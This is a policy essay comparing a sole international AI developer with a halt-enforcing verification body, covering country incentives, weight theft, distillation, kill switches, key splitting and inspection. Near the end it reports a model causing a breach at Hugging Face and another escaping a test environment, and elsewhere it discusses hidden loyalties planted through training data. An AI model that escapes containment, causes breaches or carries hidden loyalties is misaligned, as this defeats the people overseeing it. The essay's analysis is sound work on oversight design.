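A sole developer could try to win over reluctant countries instead of searching them. Forethought lists what non-members in good standing would receive: cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in products made with it, a share of the profits, and a promise that nobody will use the AI to violate their sovereignty.

MacAskill reserves 10 per cent of the equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half by population. If 180 countries with 8 billion people qualified and the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, a country of 5 million people would receive about $310 million, or $62 a person. China would receive about $9 billion, or a little over $6 a person. This might well persuade a small country that could never build frontier AI, but it would hardly persuade China to give up its own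 programme.

A body that only verifies can also offer countries incentives to join. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions for countries that still refuse. Belfield's agency would offer access to chips, which some governments may value more than access to somebody else's AI because they would control the chips themselves. But a body that enforces a halt cannot offer better AI than already exists. On balance, a sole developer can offer more, at least to countries that have no hope of competing.

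The exclusive developer's offer to China is weaker. Under MacAskill's voting rules, whether a country is in good standing would be a major decision, so the United States could block it alone. China could open its data centres to inspectors and still lose its reward. The promise about sovereignty also gives China less than it seems to, because under a general halt there would be no monopolist to threaten that sovereignty.

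In the earlier example, 20 groups each had a 5 per cent chance of escaping notice, and the chance that at least one escaped was 64 per cent. If generous terms persuade 15 of them not to try, that chance falls to 23 per cent. Inspectors would still have to check all 20, because they would not know which 15 had been persuaded and a government could take the money and cheat anyway. The countries that accepted the terms would be easier to check because they had agreed to inspection.

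The result also depends on who is left. If one of the remaining five is a large country with its own chips and no inspectors, its chance of escaping notice might be 50 per cent instead of 5. The combined chance is then

1 − 0.5 × 0.95^4 ≈ 0.59,

or 59 per cent, nearly as high as before the project had made any offers. To bring it down again, the project would have to get inspectors into that country, and for China the price would probably be a larger share of the votes than MacAskill's plan allows.

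## What must be checked because the body builds AI

Finding every hidden chip would not protect the monopoly if the body's own models leaked. Because the body would own the most capable AI in the world, its members would have to keep outsiders from copying it and one another from seizing it. Someone would also have to check that the developers were working safely. A body that only verifies would have no models of its own, so it could skip some of this work, but some of it replaces checks that a world with many lawful developers would need anyway.

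### Theft of the weights

Over a connection of ten gigabits a second, a thief could carry away a model with a trillion weights of one byte each in 13 minutes. The thief would then need few chips to run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes

10^12 / (8 × 10^10) = 12.5,

or 13 chips. The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 unmonitored. A thief could therefore run the sole developer's best model on a legal cluster, and inspectors would have no hidden training run to find.

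Theft also removes much of the lead. A hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need nearly 32 years to match a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, but it could steal the finished model in an afternoon. It would still lack the chips to develop the next model quickly or to run millions of copies. The sole developer would therefore keep some advantage over a government seeking dominance, but not over someone who wanted help with a pathogen. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that thieves could strip out a model's safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version widely.

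Inspectors cannot detect stolen model weights by checking for missing material, as they do with uranium, because copying a file leaves the original in place. They can only check the security measures that protect the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, since an intelligence service that had stolen weights would have no reason to announce it. The same report warns that present security may not withstand sophisticated attackers, and that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years.

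Security specialists use a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and level 5 is meant to stop a state that has made the organisation its priority target. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier companies were between levels 2 and 3. A sole developer would need level 5 from the start, because every intelligence service outside the project would want its weights.

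The body would also have to protect its training methods, which an employee can memorise, unlike the trillion numbers that make up a model's weights. RAND considers methods harder to guard than weights because so many people and documents hold a part of them, though it thinks organisations can reduce the risk substantially.

Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping a model's weights in very few places, under security that another party can verify. They reason that inspectors can monitor everything a model does only if they know where every copy is. An agreement that limited how people use AI would need this precaution with or without a monopoly.

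### Copying a model by questioning it

Outsiders can also learn from a model without breaking in. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, and AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

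*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, also describes a larger campaign, which Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Between 22 April and 5 June 2026, they held over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could match. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as near-identical requests that arrive tens of thousands of times.

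In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) have since made wider accusations. They name six Chinese companies, call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, and say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and described distillation as common practice. The exchange counts come from the company that complains of the copying, and SCSP points out that nobody has independently verified them.

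The evidence that the copying took place is clearer than the evidence of how much it helped. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by one of the developers of the open Olmo models, estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion fragments of text, enough to improve the later stages of training noticeably. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have made almost no difference. The essay also notes that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a model worse. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), copied answers mostly serve as starting material, and the large gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks with checkable answers. A company needs its own chips for reinforcement learning.

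The results are consistent with distillation giving a partial benefit. In an April 2026 memorandum, summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the White House acknowledged that distilled models do not fully replicate the originals, though they perform comparably on selected tests at lower cost. SCSP reports that the American lead over China on an index of more than 50 such tests shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November. It warns that these figures do not prove that distillation caused the narrowing.

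Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a developer to catch up and not to overtake. This is some comfort to a company that wants to stay ahead of its competitors. It is less comfort to a treaty body, whose monopoly is meant to keep others from reaching a dangerous level at all. Nor would the copying necessarily show up as a forbidden run. Training a model of 100 billion weights on 400 billion fragments takes

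6 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^11 = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP,

which is less than a quarter of MAGIC's limit. A thousand H100s would need about a week. The MIRI draft's separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training would catch this run, but not a run a third of that size with fewer answers.

A sole developer would be better placed to notice such campaigns than today's companies. The American agencies urge companies to pool their records because copiers spread their requests over several providers, whereas a sole developer would receive every request for frontier AI. But it could prevent distillation entirely only by refusing to sell access, which is much of what it has to offer. Under MacAskill's plan, access to the project's models is part of the reward for not building a rival, but that access would also provide outputs that could be used to train one.

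The models available for copying would keep improving under a monopoly, whereas a halt would limit copying to the models already on sale. Guarding against distillation is therefore extra work compared with a halt, and it becomes more important with each release.

### The number of places to guard

Compared with a world of many developers, the sole developer has less to guard. Suppose that ten companies each run a 10 per cent risk of losing their weights in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses them is

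1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

One developer with better security might bring the annual risk of weight theft down to 5 per cent. Forethought lists being able to secure the weights more easily among the advantages of a monopoly, and on these illustrative numbers the advantage is large. Over ten years, though, even a 5 per cent annual risk adds up to about a 40 per cent chance of at least one theft. A theft would also matter more, because it would create the sole developer's only rival rather than add an eleventh competitor to a field of ten.

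The comparison assumes that the developer works in one place. If it kept working copies of its model at five sites, each with a 5 per cent risk, the combined risk would be about 23 per cent. Forethought accepts that involving more countries could make security harder. But if the project put everything at one site, the host country would have power over the whole project.

### Keeping the host country from taking over

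A government that seized the sole developer could gain the world's only frontier AI, whereas seizing a body that only verifies would gain it little beyond cameras and records. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, takes the danger of seizure seriously even for his own proposal, in which people and governments around the world would buy shares in AI companies. He suggests legal obstacles to expropriation, regular public pledges by the host government, and data centres in several countries, so that the other governments could seize those in their territory if the host broke its pledges.

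The United States would hold a majority of the votes in MacAskill's project, and the project would probably hire an American company, so he is most concerned about a takeover by the United States. His plan has three safeguards, and the other members would need some way to confirm that each worked.

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. Members could verify the split by counting chips and checking serial numbers. But a government that seized the American half could also commandeer chips from American cloud companies, so the other members would want to know how many chips there were in the entire United States. Worldwide chip accounting would already supply that figure, so this check would add little work.

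The data centres would also have kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. A switch that sends a stop signal is weak because whoever controls the building can cut the cable. A better design would make the chips stop unless they regularly received fresh permission. Members could test it by withholding permission from a random sample of chips while their own engineers watched, and by taking some chips apart to look for alterations. They would have to repeat these tests whenever the host replaced hardware or updated software. A successful test would show that the switch worked that day, but the host could still have a way round it in reserve.

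The rules for using the switch matter as much as the hardware. If each of nine founders could stop the project alone, and each had a 2 per cent chance a year of doing so by mistake or as blackmail, the chance of at least one such stoppage would be

1 − 0.98^9 ≈ 0.17.

Bostrom mentions an arrangement in which a set number of key-holders must act together to disable the hardware. If six of the nine had to agree to stop the project, the United States and three allies could keep it running. If six had to agree to renew permission, any four could stop the project by refusing. The second rule protects better against a takeover but makes stoppages for bad reasons more likely.

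MacAskill's third safeguard, "if technically feasible", is to encrypt the weights and give each founder part of the key, so that nobody could decrypt them without two thirds of the founders. Cryptographers know how to divide a key this way. They hide it in a curve that six points determine, and give each founder one point. Six founders can reconstruct the curve and read off the key, while five learn nothing about it. Each founder can also check mathematically that its point is genuine without revealing it to the others.

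Encrypting the weights protects the stored file but not a model in use. Chips cannot compute with encrypted weights at any practical speed, so the weights must be readable inside the data centre whenever the model is training or answering questions, and the host could take them then. *AI Security Priorities* recommends research on hardware that would protect weights even from top-tier attackers, but the founders would have to trust whoever designed and made it.

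They would also have to confirm that nobody had made an extra copy before the encryption. This is hard to prove, as are other claims that something did not happen. Limits on outgoing traffic would help. If a site could send out only a million bytes a second, a trillion-byte model would take nearly 12 days to leave, and network taps could raise an alarm long before that. Guards would have to search people as well as watch the cables, because a drive that holds the whole model fits in a pocket.

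The hired company is a separate danger. MacAskill wants rules that prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Members could rerun randomly chosen parts of the training, as inspectors would for any declared run, to confirm that the company used the approved data and code. But a hidden loyalty might come from examples that looked harmless to the people who approved them, and tests can't rule out such a loyalty. A second company could search for hidden loyalties independently, but that would give more people access to the weights.

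### Who inspects the developer

Inspecting one developer takes fewer people than inspecting ten, but if the same body polices AI and builds it, its inspectors work for the organisation they inspect. An honest report of poor security in the body's own laboratory would embarrass it and might delay its next model. Its inspectors would also visit companies that build lawful AI systems, and would learn the methods of some that might compete with some of the body's products.

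The project's control over the rules makes the conflict worse. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the project could change the compute threshold above which others need permission, and it would decide which non-members were in good standing. It could lower the threshold to reduce competition, or raise it because it was short of inspectors. The state of the technology might also justify either change, so outsiders would struggle to tell why the project had made it.

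Until 1975, a single US agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split the agency after critics complained that it put promotion ahead of regulation.

The consultants in 1946, however, believed that people who build a technology inspect it better. That is a good reason to hire experienced developers as inspectors, since someone who has trained a frontier model will know where another team could hide a training run, but it is a weaker reason to keep inspectors and developers under the same management. A separate inspectorate with its own budget could borrow engineers from the developer for a few years at a time, though engineers who expected to return might go easy on their old colleagues.

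Some checks have to be made inside the laboratory. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes such checks for a hypothetical project run by the American government. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to refuse a new training run. An audit team would examine how managers handled risks, and a separate group would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Engineers could call an emergency pause themselves, and anyone who disagreed with a safety decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously.

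The engineers would report dangerous abilities at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list, and each time effective compute (computation adjusted for better methods) grew by a set factor. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that this factor was two in OpenAI's framework, four in Anthropic's and six in Google DeepMind's. If effective compute grew 64-fold, this rule would require six reports with OpenAI's factor, three with Anthropic's and two with Google DeepMind's. For emergencies, she suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for urgent warnings to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

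An international body would need to send these warnings to every member at once. If the warnings went first to the managers or the host government, the other members would depend on the people they were trying to check.

The closest existing practice is voluntary. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish independently within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements show that developers can let outsiders in without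 giving up all their secrets. But the companies chose the assessors and agreed the terms with them, whereas a treaty would have to let members appoint inspectors whom the developer could not send away.

### Outside inspection of jointly owned uranium plants

Governments have already had to decide whether countries that run a sensitive plant together also need outside inspectors. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, and their company, Urenco, still has plants in all three countries. Each partner has reason to notice if another misuses a plant, but the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, still check the plants in Germany and the Netherlands.

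In the early 1980s, the Urenco governments and other owners of centrifuge technology agreed on how to let inspectors into their centrifuge halls. Inspectors could visit at short notice to look for signs of weapons-grade enrichment, but the owners could keep design details secret. A sole AI developer would need a similar compromise, because inspectors who learned all its methods would be another possible source of leaks.

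Urenco also shows how knowledge can escape from a well-inspected project. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for its bomb. Inspectors who measured uranium could not have caught him, because no uranium was missing.

In 2005, an expert group convened by the head of the IAEA examined joint ownership more generally in *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. The group expected staff from several countries to watch one another, which would make it harder for the host to divert material or break away. Fewer plants would also mean fewer sites to protect. But partners might acquire sensitive knowledge. The group saw joint ownership as an addition to IAEA inspection and did not propose replacing the inspectors.

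The same division of labour would suit a sole AI developer, with partners inside it and a separate inspectorate outside. But governments would then have created a verification body as well as a developer. If that body also searched for hidden projects, the developer would not have to police its competitors, and the inspectors would check the developer along with their other sites.

### Whether the body should be exempt from the limit

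A more basic objection is that nobody should be allowed to carry out training runs above the threshold. Countries will want to carry out their own if such runs are safe, and an international organisation can't be sure they are safe if nobody can. Exempting an international organisation also makes the ban harder to defend in public, since people may accept a ban that applies to everyone but resent one that lets a chosen group do something considered too dangerous for others.

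Recent accidents give the objection some support. In July 2026, OpenAI said one of its own models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had reported that another unreleased model had escaped from an isolated test environment.

Supporters of a sole developer reply that the danger of a training run depends on who carries it out and how, and that a monopolist does not have to rush. MacAskill thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. The project could also favour helpful uses of AI over military ones.

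The two sides disagree about how much a developer's care reduces the risk. Suppose that a hurried developer has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of each new model, and a careful one a 1 per cent chance. If ten hurried companies train one model each, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing control of at least one is 65 per cent. If one careful body trains ten models in succession, it is about 10 per cent. But if nobody knows how to make such a system safe, care may reduce the risk very little. If the body's risk is also 10 per cent per model, the chance over ten models is again 65 per cent. MIRI's researchers think the world is close to this last case, which is why they would give no one an exemption.

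The supporters' reply means that, before each new model, people independent of the developer must decide whether it has shown that the model will be safe. A halt avoids this task, because its inspectors need to establish only that nobody is training models. Those overseeing the sole developer would have to predict what an unfamiliar system might do, and good behaviour in a test does not prove good behaviour afterwards. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes formal checkpoints for these decisions and wants the project to remain free to abandon rapid development altogether. If the evidence of safety fell short for years, governments would have to keep enforcing the ban on everyone else while paying for, guarding and inspecting a laboratory that was not allowed to proceed.
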